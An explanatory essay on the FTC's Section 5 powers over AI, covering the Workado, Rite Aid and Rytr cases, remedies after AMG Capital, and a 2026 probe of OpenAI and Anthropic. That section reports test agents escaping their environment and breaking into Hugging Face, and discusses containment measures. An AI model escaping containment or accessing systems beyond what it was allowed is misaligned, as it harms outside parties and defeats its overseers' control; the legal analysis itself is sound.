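# The Federal Trade Commission's legal authority over AI: Section 5 and its limits

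## What Section 5 prohibits and how it applies to AI products

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency for consumer protection and competition. Congress created it in 1914 and designed it to have five commissioners, whom the President could dismiss only for reasons listed in the law. Commissioners have since lost that protection. The agency's main consumer protection power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Because the United States has no general AI statute, much federal action against AI companies relies on this ban.

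Section 5 does not mention AI or any other technology, because Congress kept it general on purpose. The 1914 Act banned only "unfair methods of competition", and according to the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the legislators who drafted it thought that listing every forbidden practice would be "an endless task". In 1938 Congress added the ban on unfair or deceptive acts or practices so that the FTC could protect consumers directly, not only by policing how businesses treated their rivals. This ban covers conduct in commerce whatever the product, so it applies to lies about a chatbot just as it does to lies about a weight-loss pill. The ban on unfair methods of competition is still in Section 5 and gives the FTC a separate power over antitrust violations.

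"Unfair" and "deceptive" are separate grounds with separate tests, and the FTC needs to prove only one of them.

### Deception and the Workado case

The working definition of deception comes from the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a letter to Congress from which two commissioners dissented. It has three elements: a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead; it must be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances; and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

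The FTC does not have to prove that a claim actually deceived anyone, only that it was "likely to mislead." If a claim is express, its wording establishes its meaning. If it is implied, the FTC looks at the whole advertisement and sometimes needs outside evidence, such as a consumer survey, of how people understood it. Omitting a fact can also be deceptive, but only if the fact was needed to keep the rest from misleading people. Accurate fine print does not necessarily correct a false headline, since many reasonable people never read that far.

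The reasonable consumer is a member of the audience the seller is addressing. The FTC judges an advertisement for children by its effect on an ordinary child, and one for doctors in light of what doctors know. Sellers are not liable for every misreading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark (the FTC's example), but if an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Obvious exaggeration, or puffery, is generally safe, but the Commission once refused to excuse the phrase "electronic miracle" for a television antenna because the grossly exaggerated claims around it made buyers more likely to believe it. AI advertising often contains similar exaggeration, though a specific performance figure is much easier for the FTC to challenge.

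Materiality is usually easy to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it treats claims about a product's safety, cost or efficacy in much the same way. It also needs no separate proof of harm, because in its view a customer who would have chosen differently without the deception has already been injured.

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado claimed the tool was over 98 percent accurate on all types of AI-generated text. Testing put the figure at around 53 percent for non-academic AI-generated text. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Workado took the underlying model from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models. According to the complaint, which the watchdog Truth in Advertising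 quoted in *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025), the model was trained only on abstracts of scholarly articles, and Workado never tested whether it worked as well on the marketing copy and other plain-language text that its customers typically submitted.

These facts satisfy each element fairly easily. The 98 percent claim was express, so its meaning didn't have to be argued. A reasonable customer would assume that it held for ordinary writing, especially since Workado said its training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Customers use a detector for its accuracy, so the claim was clearly material.

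The FTC alleged that the claim was false or misleading, *or* that Workado lacked evidence for it when it made the claim. Under long-standing FTC doctrine, an advertiser who makes an objective claim implies that it has a reasonable basis for that claim. A company can therefore violate Section 5 by publishing a benchmark figure it never checked, even if the figure turns out to be right. Relying on somebody else's model does not excuse the company, and the FTC does not have to prove intent.

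Chris Mufarrige, director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said in the agency's April 2025 announcement that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That comparison calls for some caution because the 53 percent figure, as the FTC's analysis describes it, is only the share of AI-written passages that the model identified correctly. A fair comparison would also need the rate at which it wrongly labeled human writing as AI-written. The charge did not depend on the comparison, however, since 53 percent is far below the claimed 98 percent.

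Workado settled, and the Commission approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The order covers any product for detecting AI-generated text, images or video. Workado may not make claims about how well such a product works unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep that evidence, describe it on its website, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. Most of these requirements last 20 years, and each violation could cost Workado up to $53,088. None of the order's nine provisions requires Workado to pay anything for the original claim; the FTC's powers to obtain refunds and penalties are narrow.

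### Unfairness and the Rite Aid case

A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no false statement. Congress defined unfairness in the *Federal Trade Commission Act Amendments of 1994*, in a passage now at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC may declare a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC may also consider established public policy as evidence, but not as a primary basis for its decision.

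That last restriction came out of a dispute in the 1970s. In 1964 the FTC had named three signs of unfairness: injury to consumers, conflict with public policy, and immoral or unscrupulous conduct. The Supreme Court quoted the list with apparent approval in 1972, and the agency began to propose ambitious rules based on it. In the best known proposal, in 1978, FTC staff called for a ban on most television advertising to children. Mnookin and Foote (1980), in *The "kid vid" crusade*, noted that the staff relied mainly on unfairness, which had few legal precedents, rather than on deception, which was a better established but more restrictive standard.

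In reaction, the Washington Post called the FTC the "National Nanny" and Congress at one point refused to fund the agency, which closed for several days, according to a 2003 paper on unfairness by J. Howard Beales, a former director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection. The FTC abandoned the children's advertising rule, and Congress barred it from trying again, according to a paper by the law firm Collier Shannon Scott. Beales complained that the old test let commissioners act on their personal values without asking what consumers would lose. This is one side's reading of the period, since Beales favoured a cost-benefit approach and helped to apply it, but the agency moved in the same direction. In December 1980 all five commissioners, including Michael Pertschuk, the chairman who had led the campaign against children's advertising, signed the statement that made consumer injury the centre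 of the test. The statement still allowed public policy alone to decide a case, until Congress ended this in 1994, when it reauthorized the FTC for the first time in fourteen years.

The FTC's 1980 statement remains the best guide to what the three parts mean. Substantial injury is usually a loss of money or a risk to health or safety. A small harm to a great many people can qualify, but emotional distress ordinarily does not. An injury counts as unavoidable if the seller's conduct interferes with a free choice, and the FTC does not expect people to hire experts to test what they buy. When the FTC weighs benefits, it must also count the costs of a remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. An AI company would presumably begin its defense with these costs.

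Beales describes deception as a shortcut through this analysis. False claims almost never have benefits worth weighing, so the FTC can skip that step. The shortcut was unavailable in an older case, in which International Harvester did not warn farmers that hot fuel could erupt from a tractor's tank. The Commission held that the silence was not deceptive because the accident rate was below 0.001 percent. It still found the silence unfair because the injuries were severe, a warning would have cost very little, and farmers had no other way to learn of the danger.

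The main AI example is Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Cameras compared shoppers' faces with a database of at least tens of thousands of images, and the system alerted employees by phone when it found a supposed match. The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid (2023) says the system was often wrong. In about eight months it produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the store that had added the person to the database. A single image set off more than 900 alerts in five days, across more than 130 stores. In one incident, employees called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture they described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

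*Substantial injury.* Employees who acted on false matches followed and searched customers, accused them in public, called the police and ordered people out before they could buy medicine. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC also listed humiliation and severe emotional distress, which ordinarily would not be enough under its own 1980 statement. The refused purchases, the searches and the risk of wrongful arrest make this element solid.

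The injury was *not reasonably avoidable*. Rite Aid did not tell customers the cameras' purpose and instructed employees not to reveal it, so customers could not have known to shop elsewhere to avoid the system.

*Not outweighed by benefits.* The FTC asserted in a single sentence that benefits did not outweigh the harms, and it did not estimate how much theft the system had prevented. Its answer would probably be that it charged Rite Aid with using facial recognition without reasonable precautions, and did not claim that using the technology in shops is unfair in itself. It alleged that the company did not test accuracy before or after deployment, did not enforce its own standards for image quality, barely trained its staff and kept no useful record of false alarms. Both vendors had disclaimed the accuracy of their systems, one of them in the contract. On this framing, the benefit to be weighed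 is whatever Rite Aid gained by skipping these precautions, which is much smaller than the benefit of catching shoplifters.

A court might have pressed the FTC harder on this, but Rite Aid settled. Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023) reports that the company said it fundamentally disagreed with the facial recognition allegations. Under the terms in the FTC's December 2023 announcement, Rite Aid may not use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It must also delete the images it collected and any algorithms or other products developed from them. The deletion term may worry a company whose main asset is a trained model more than the ban would. If Rite Aid uses other automated biometric systems to track or flag customers, it must notify people when it enrolls them or acts against them, investigate their complaints, and shut the system down if it cannot control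 the risks.

### From investigation to order

An FTC case usually starts in private. In consumer protection matters, according to the agency's 2025 overview of its enforcement authority, staff compel evidence with a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that can require documents, testimony and written answers. A company that objects can petition the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

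Once the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they can vote to issue a complaint. Most of what follows depends on whether the company wants to fight:

- **Consent order.** The company accepts stated terms, usually without admitting liability, and gives up its right to appeal. The FTC takes public comments, normally for 30 days, before it decides whether to make the order final. Workado took this route.
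- **In-house hearing.** An administrative law judge at the FTC holds a trial and issues an initial decision. Either side can appeal to the commissioners, and a company that loses there can go to a federal court of appeals.
- **Federal court.** The FTC can skip its own process and ask a judge for an injunction under Section 13(b) of the Act. It filed the Rite Aid complaint in federal court, together with a settlement for the court to approve.

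A company that violates a final Commission order faces civil penalties for each violation. The Commission can enforce an order years after issuing it. Rite Aid had been under an FTC data security order since 2010, and the 2023 complaint also charged it with violating that order.

Settlements are quick, but they make weak precedents. No judge decided whether Workado's or Rite Aid's conduct met the legal tests, and a consent order binds only the company that signs it. In the 1994 amendments, Congress also stopped the FTC from using consent orders as a basis for penalties against other companies that knew about them. Other AI companies would be wise to read these orders as the agency's view of what the law requires, but courts have largely not tested the theories behind them. That matters more when the FTC reads the law aggressively, as in its case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool other people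 could use to deceive.

Section 6(b) of the Act also lets the FTC order companies to file written reports about their business and practices, even for studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. In September 2025 it used this power to study AI chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. The FTC's announcement names seven recipients: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency wanted to know what steps, if any, the companies had taken to protect young users, as Ortutay (2025) reported in *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*. In a statement on the study, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak said she had urged it after reports that employees at some companies may have warned that safeguards for young users were inadequate.

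The orders legally required the seven companies to answer, and any that default can face daily penalties. The orders are not accusations, and they do not change what a chatbot may do. The FTC can publish parts of what it learns when that serves the public interest, as it did with a 2016 report on companies that buy patents to enforce them. To make a company change its product, the FTC would still need a case under Section 5 or some other law.

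### Who is outside the FTC's reach

Section 5 gives the FTC no authority over banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions, airlines, common carriers (companies that carry passengers, goods or communications for the public) or businesses subject to a 1921 law on meatpacking and livestock markets. Other regulators supervise most of these industries. The exemptions do not extend to suppliers, so a software company that sells a chatbot to a bank still has to comply with Section 5.

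Most nonprofits are also outside the FTC's authority. The FTC Act covers a corporation that carries on business for its own profit "or that of its members", which excludes a genuine charity but can include a trade association that works for its members' commercial benefit.

Private individuals cannot sue under Section 5. The Act gives them no right to sue, and in 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to infer one in *Holloway v. Bristol-Myers*. A shopper whom Rite Aid wrongly accused could complain to the FTC or sue under state law, but could not sue under Section 5.

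## When the maker of an AI system is liable for harm: Rytr, OpenAI and Anthropic

Workado made a false claim about its own product, and Rite Aid used a faulty system on its own customers. Responsibility is harder to assign when someone misuses an AI system that another company built, or when the system does damage that nobody asked for. The FTC has taken two opposite positions on misuse by customers, both in the case of Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. Damage that nobody asked for became a pressing issue for the agency in 2026, during its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

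### The 2024 complaint against Rytr

Rytr offers more than 40 uses for its assistant, from emails to social media ads, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. One was called "Testimonial & Review". On September 25, 2024, the FTC published a complaint about this feature and a consent order to settle it.

The FTC's main factual allegation was that the tool's reviews contained "specific, often material details" unrelated to what the user had typed, according to the complaint as quoted in Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*. Someone who entered little more than a product's name could get a review praising features that nobody had tried. The FTC also alleged that some subscribers generated reviews in bulk. Hogan Lovells put the number at tens of thousands for some users, while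 the FTC later described it as "hundreds or even thousands".

The FTC charged Rytr under two theories. The first was means and instrumentalities, under which a company violates Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive, even if it deceives nobody itself. The second was unfairness. Rytr offered a service that could generate large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy, and the FTC said this service had "no or de minimis legitimate use".

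Rytr accepted an order that banned it from offering any service dedicated to or promoted for writing consumer reviews or testimonials. The Democratic majority made the order final on December 16, 2024, over the dissents of two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak. Ferguson wrote that the majority's theory would condemn anyone who makes pencils, printers, smartphones or any other tool somebody might use to write a false advertisement. Holyoak wrote that unfairness requires "proof – not speculation – of harm" and objected to banning a useful feature just because people could misuse it.

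### The 2025 reversal

A year later Ferguson was chairman and Holyoak had left. The only other commissioner was Mark Meador, also a Republican. The White House's AI Action Plan had told the FTC in July 2025 to review its past orders and try to reverse any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December the two commissioners set aside the entire Rytr order, with Rytr's consent. Hogan Lovells counted only a handful of cases in 25 years in which the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative, nearly all of them to modify an order rather than cancel it.

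In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and Meador accepted that means-and-instrumentalities liability exists. They cited appeals court decisions from the early 1960s and named three situations in which this liability may apply.

A supplier can be liable if it gives sellers deceptive marketing material that they then use on consumers. The FTC alleged only that Rytr's customers might have used its tool to write such material, not that Rytr wrote any itself. It did not identify any false review that someone had created with the tool and used.

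A supplier can also be liable for a product that is inherently deceptive. The two commissioners thought it "plainly wrong" to call a product that if it has a legitimate use, and the FTC had conceded in its 2024 complaint that Rytr's product had one, since customers could treat the output as a first draft to edit.

Finally, a supplier is liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5. The case against Rytr came closest to meeting this test with the bulk users. But the FTC never alleged that Rytr knew or should have known what those users did with their reviews, or even that anyone had published them.

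The commissioners thought the unfairness charge failed two of the three parts of the test. On injury, they said the complaint contained no facts showing that the tool had harmed consumers or was likely to. On benefits, they said the claim that the service had almost no legitimate use contradicted the complaint's own description of a tool that helped people write reviews quickly. They added that consumers gain from new tools in general, and that almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses.

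### Which side had the better argument

The 2024 majority could have answered much of this. Unlike a pencil maker, Rytr offered a separate feature for writing reviews, and the order removed only that feature. Its software, unlike a pencil, could also make up details. Because a review reports someone's experience, a review with made-up details is false unless the user corrects them or happens to have had that experience. No one has ten thousand honest reviews to write in a month, so a company whose own records show that kind of use arguably has reason to know that reviews are being faked.

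The 2025 reasoning on benefits is also weak. Ferguson and Meador treated the tool's ability to write "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly" as evidence that it was useful. That ability is a benefit only if the reviews are true, because speed and a convincing tone are what make the tool harmful when it writes false ones.

Even so, the reversal seems right given the complaint the FTC filed. Fake reviews hurt shoppers only if shoppers can read them, and the agency did not allege that any had ever reached a website, though its staff had the power to find out. The ban was also broader than the FTC's theory justified, because it would have stopped Rytr from selling a tool that only tidied up a customer's own notes. A complaint that identified a few dozen published fakes and cited an internal email showing that Rytr knew about them would probably have met the knowledge test, even as Ferguson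 and Meador stated it.

The law firm Hinch Newman, in *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability*, suggested that the decision may significantly limit the theory. The decision shows how the present Commission will use the theory, but it does not bind courts, and later commissioners could return to the 2024 view. The agency also still pursues companies that help others cheat. Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, said the FTC was acting against firms that help dishonest merchants collect payments, and cited a $5 million settlement with the payment company Paddle.

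### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. On September 30 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. A senior official told Reuters that Ferguson had already been concerned about the companies before the break-in made the issue more urgent (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

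The formal demands followed on October 14. Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) that they ran to more than 50 pages for each company and covered marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Under Section 5, the incident records could support an unfairness charge and the marketing materials a deception charge.

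The FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the same day Anthropic was pitching its stock offering to investors. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

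METR's position is less clear. It is a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, and it sells no chatbot to the public. The official who spoke to Reuters listed it among the organizations whose executives the FTC planned to question, but *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes it as a subject of the investigation alongside the labs. METR seems more useful to the FTC as a witness than as a target. The agency can demand documents from anyone who may hold relevant evidence, but it generally can't sue a genuine nonprofit under Section 5.

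Ferguson has tried to combine this investigation with a modest view of the agency's role. In April 2026 he told lawmakers that the FTC should use its existing powers and not be an overarching regulator of AI, as Koenig reported in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (2026). At a Reuters event on September 25 he applied those powers to agents, complaining that people talk about agents as if they were human, which he saw as a way to shield companies from liability. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an opinion piece by Zweifel-Keegan for a privacy professionals' association, quotes him as saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

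The analogy is imperfect because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Judging by the Reuters account of the same remarks, Ferguson's answer is that the company did tell them to run a cybersecurity test, and should pay for the harm if the test turns into a real hack.

Intent is the main obstacle to criminal liability. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the chief federal hacking statute, requires prosecutors to show that a defendant knowingly or intentionally gained unauthorized access. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not be looking at a charge under the current statute (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacks (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should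 be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Section 5 does not require intent, so it is one of the few federal laws that might already apply.

### Why Rytr need not block a case

The FTC has announced no charges against OpenAI or Anthropic, so the rest of this section analyzes how a case could go, and the agency may disagree.

An important factual difference helps reconcile Ferguson's position on Rytr with his position on agents. The concern about Rytr was what customers would do with its tool, but OpenAI both made and ran its agents, so it has no customer to blame. The Rytr complaint also lacked any actual harm, while the OpenAI case involved a break-in. The FTC could charge OpenAI with its own failure to contain a dangerous test, so it would not need the means-and-instrumentalities theory.

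Rytr would matter much more if a paying customer had set the agent to work. The developer could then say that it had sold a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses, and the FTC would probably have to prove that the developer knew or had reason to know about the danger. Each incident makes that easier to prove. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, made a similar argument to Johnson about hacking law, saying that only the company involved in the first case could say it did not know its agents might behave this way.

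### Unfairness when agents harm an outsider

The nearest precedents are about data security. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computer systems three times and stole the payment card details of hundreds of thousands of guests. The FTC called Wyndham's security unfair, alleging among other things that it used easily guessed passwords and stored card numbers in readable text. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia refused to dismiss the case, holding that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if criminals caused it more directly. An AI developer would have a weaker defense than Wyndham on this point, because its conduct would lead to the harm without an outside criminal's involvement.

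The law requires an injury to *consumers*, however, and Hugging Face is a business. A federal district court in Illinois accepted in *FTC v. IFC Credit* (2008) that small businesses can count as consumers, but a technology company that hosts much of the world's AI software has a weaker claim to that status. The FTC would have a stronger case if it relied on injury to the people who use the platform, who need not be OpenAI's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the federal appeals court in San Francisco held a company liable for an online service that fraudsters used to draw checks on other people's bank accounts, even though the account holders had never dealt with the company.

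The FTC would then have to show what the users lost. Stolen credentials, exposed private files or a long outage that cost them money could all qualify. If the agents touched only the platform's internal systems, the agency would have to argue that the intrusion was *likely* to cause substantial injury, and a defendant should contest this point most strongly. General fear of rogue AI, even if widespread, is not an injury under Section 5.

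The FTC should easily be able to show that a platform's users could not reasonably have avoided the harm, because they cannot protect themselves from another company's experiment if they have never heard of it.

The last part of the test, on benefits, depends on how the FTC describes the practice. OpenAI could argue that it has to test whether its models can hack before releasing them, and that this protects everyone. The FTC would do better to accept that and challenge the missing precautions, as it did with Rite Aid. The court in *Wyndham* described the inquiry as comparing the likelihood and size of the harm at a given level of security with the cost of better security. For an agent test, the obvious precautions are to cut the test environment off from the internet, limit the agents' permissions, have someone monitor them, and keep a way to stop them. These seem cheap compared with training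 a frontier model, though isolation can make a test less realistic, and a company could fairly weigh that against it.

A developer would also argue that nobody had told it what the standard was. Wyndham lost with the same argument, partly because the FTC had already published security advice and earlier complaints about similar failings. No comparable record exists for containing AI agents. Zweifel-Keegan argued that Ferguson's conference remark that "audit trails tell the real story" creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies need detailed logs of who authorized each task and within what limits. That reads a lot into one sentence, though such logs are a sensible precaution. Repeated incidents are better evidence of notice. The court thought that Wyndham should have realized, at least after the second attack, that its security might fail the test. By the same reasoning, a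 second escape would be much harder for a developer to defend than the first.

Even if the FTC proved its case, it would have to write an order that a court could enforce. At LabMD, a medical laboratory, an employee installed a file-sharing program that exposed data on about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the laboratory to set up a reasonable security program. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the federal appeals court in Atlanta assumed for the sake of argument that the poor security was unfair, but threw out the order because it did not specify what the company had to do or stop doing. An order to keep agents under reasonable control would have the same defect. An order forbidding hacking tests on any machine with an internet connection would be much safer in court, but could be out of date within a year. The FTC could not count on avoiding the Atlanta court, because a company that loses in the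 agency's in-house process can appeal in any circuit where it does business, and OpenAI does business in all of them. A settlement would avoid most of these problems, and the FTC usually gets its terms by settling.

### Safety promises as claims to consumers

Deception may be the easier charge because the FTC would only have to show that a company's safety practices differed from what it said about them, and that the difference could matter to customers. It would not have to prove an injury or decide how much security is enough.

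On September 29, 2026, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, leading AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump at the White House. Trump compared the pledge to a constitution, but the companies had agreed to rules similar to their existing practices, as Walker reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan wrote that the FTC can enforce commitments of this kind, which is true in a limited sense. The agency can charge a company with deception if the company tells the public that it follows the commitments and does not, but it cannot enforce the pledge as a contract or regulation. It has brought many deception cases against businesses that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary privacy programs, including a program for data transfers from Europe.

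OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months before the companies signed the pledge, so the break-in cannot show that anyone broke it. To apply this theory to the July events, the FTC would need an earlier statement, such as a published safety policy or a sales document, which may be why it asked for marketing materials. A claim that a company runs all hacking tests in isolated environments would also be easier to disprove than a promise to build best practices into development, which is consistent with almost any conduct. Companies that make the most detailed promises therefore take on the most legal risk, and their lawyers may advise them to be less specific.

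The FTC could also have trouble with materiality, because a company can try to rebut its presumption that safety claims matter to buyers. The company could borrow an argument from Mufarrige, the FTC's own consumer protection director, who said in March 2026 that privacy is often a secondary characteristic of a product, so claims about it may be less likely to affect what people buy. He also said that drivers do not need to know how their engines work. A person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot may care just as little about how its maker isolates unreleased models. But a hospital or bank that gives an agent access to its network would care a lot, so the FTC should build its case around customers like these.

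Promises about the chatbot itself are closer to what ordinary buyers care about. On October 14, the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI over such promises under consumer protection laws. They allege that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety, according to Curi.

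## Refunds, penalties and rules after AMG Capital Management

A company can violate Section 5 and keep all the money it made by doing so. Workado paid nothing for its false accuracy claim, and if it had fought the case, the FTC would have had no easy way to get refunds for Workado's customers. The agency had an easy way to get refunds for about forty years, until the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in AMG Capital Management.

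### The payday-lending case

*AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) concerned Scott Tucker, whose companies made short-term loans online. The main terms of a $300 loan typically suggested that a single payment of $390 would settle it. The Supreme Court noted that under the fine print the loan renewed automatically unless the customer opted out, and a borrower who missed this could end up paying $975. Between 2008 and 2012 the companies made more than 5 million loans, with over $1.3 billion in deceptive charges.

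The FTC skipped its in-house process and sued Tucker in federal court under Section 13(b). The judge granted an injunction and ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion in restitution (returning what customers lost) and disgorgement (giving up the profits of illegal conduct). A federal appeals court upheld the award, though two of its judges doubted the precedents they were following. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court's decision in April 2021.

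Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion relied mainly on the wording of the Act. Section 13(b) lets the FTC seek a "permanent injunction" and does not mention money. It applies when someone "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, which fits an order to stop much better than an order to repay. Most of the provision concerns temporary orders that halt a practice while the FTC decides in-house whether it is legal. Breyer also pointed to Section 19, passed two years later, which expressly allows refunds but only under certain conditions. Congress would have had little reason to set those conditions if the FTC could already get the same money without them.

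The FTC had some good replies. In 1946 and 1960 the Supreme Court had held that the power to grant injunctions under other statutes included the power to order repayment. Eight federal appeals courts had accepted the FTC's reading of Section 13(b), and Congress had amended the Act in 1994 and 2006 without rejecting that reading. Breyer answered that the older cases involved different laws and that isolated amendments do not prove that Congress approved of the lower courts' interpretation. The FTC also argued that its other powers were too weak to compensate consumers, and the Court told it to raise that with Congress.

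In fiscal year 2019, the FTC's court cases produced orders for $723.2 million in refunds and surrendered profits. On the day of the AMG ruling, the agency said Section 13(b) cases had returned $11.2 billion to consumers over the previous five years. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee, in *Cantwell-Led Bill Would Restore FTC Authority to Return Billions to Consumers*, put the total for the following five years at $2 billion.

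That comparison probably overstates the damage. Most of the earlier total seems to come from one case. The FTC reported in 2020 that Volkswagen had repaid more than $9.5 billion to buyers of diesel cars it had falsely advertised as clean. The later total also includes money from cases under other laws, so neither figure shows the effect of the ruling alone. Tucker's case is clearer evidence of that effect, because the Court overturned a $1.27 billion award but left in place the finding that the loans were deceptive.

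Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then the acting chairwoman, said the Court had "ruled in favor of scam artists and dishonest corporations". The *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) called the ruling correct but still asked Congress to restore the power.

A federal appeals court has also held that the FTC can use Section 13(b) only against a violation that is under way or about to happen. The FTC told Congress in 2021 that companies under investigation routinely argue that they have already stopped, even if they stopped only because they learned of the investigation. This argument is easy for AI companies to make, because they can often withdraw a feature or rewrite a web page in an afternoon.

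### The routes that remain

*Refunds after an in-house order.* The FTC can still get refunds for an ordinary Section 5 violation, but it must first obtain a final order through its in-house process, then sue under Section 19 and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". It has to start the in-house case within three years of the violation and file the lawsuit within a year of the order becoming final. Proving deception isn't enough to meet the Section 19 standard, because a company can deceive consumers without being dishonest. A company that advertises 98 percent accuracy without testing its product could argue that it was only careless, but it could not argue this if it had seen a test result of 53 percent.

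If conduct violates an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, the agency can go straight to court for refunds under Section 19, generally within three years. It doesn't have to prove dishonesty.

*Civil penalties* go to the US Treasury, not to customers. The FTC normally cannot get them for a first violation of Section 5, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* explains, but it can if a company violates a rule or an order. For a rule, it must also show that the company knew, or that the circumstances imply it knew, that the rule banned the conduct. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. Agencies usually raise such limits for inflation each January, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase because a lapse in government funding left it without the price data it needed (OMB's *Cancellation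 of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

The FTC can send a company a notice of penalty offenses, which describes conduct that the agency found illegal in an earlier contested case against someone else. If the company then does the same thing with actual knowledge that it is illegal, it faces the same maximum penalty. In 2021 the agency sent more than 700 companies a notice about fake reviews and misleading endorsements. The FTC cannot base a notice on a consent order such as Workado's, but it can use older rulings on unsupported advertising claims. An AI company would argue that it could not have learned how to test a chatbot from a decision about painkillers.

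Congress can also attach penalties to particular conduct by statute. Since May 19, 2026, the Take It Down Act has required online platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a victim's request. Violating that duty counts as violating an FTC rule. So does violating a 2010 law on online subscriptions, which requires sellers to disclose the important terms before charging and to offer a simple way to cancel. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, to settle a case brought partly under that law.

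The subscription law may be the FTC's best way to get money from chatbot companies, most of which charge by the month. In a 2021 settlement with the cinema subscription company MoviePass, the agency argued that the law covers lies about the service itself as well as lies about billing. If courts accept that argument, a false claim about what a paid chatbot can do could lead directly to refunds and penalties.

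### A hypothetical example

Suppose a firm falsely advertises the accuracy of an AI tool and sells it to 10,000 people for a single payment of $100 each. It takes in $1 million. The FTC would have these options:

| Route | What the FTC would need | Most it could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Section 13(b) | A current or imminent violation | An injunction, but no money |
| Section 19, after an in-house order | Dishonest or fraudulent conduct, and action within the time limits | $1 million in refunds, plus any further losses it could prove |
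| Section 19, for breaking a rule | A rule that covers the conduct | The same |
| Penalty for breaking a rule | A rule, and actual or implied knowledge | $53,088 per violation |
| Penalty after a notice | An earlier contested order on the same conduct, and actual knowledge | $53,088 per violation |
| Penalty for violating an order | A final order already in force against the firm | $53,088 per violation |

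The time limits could reduce the refunds. If the firm made 4,000 of the sales more than three years before the FTC acted, the agency could recover at most $600,000 in refunds.

Penalties depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If each sale counted as a violation, the maximum would be $530.88 million, more than 500 times what the firm took in. A court is unlikely to award that much, because the Act requires courts to consider culpability and ability to pay in rule and notice cases. If the firm had also posted 20 fake reviews and the court counted only those, the maximum would be about $1.06 million.

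No FTC rule covers AI accuracy claims in general. If this firm was careless rather than dishonest, had received no notice and was under no earlier order, the FTC could probably stop the advertising but could not make the firm repay anyone. The firm might still agree to pay to avoid years of litigation. If it accepted an order and then made 500 more sales with the same claim, it would risk penalties of up to $26.5 million.

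### Why the FTC has so few rules

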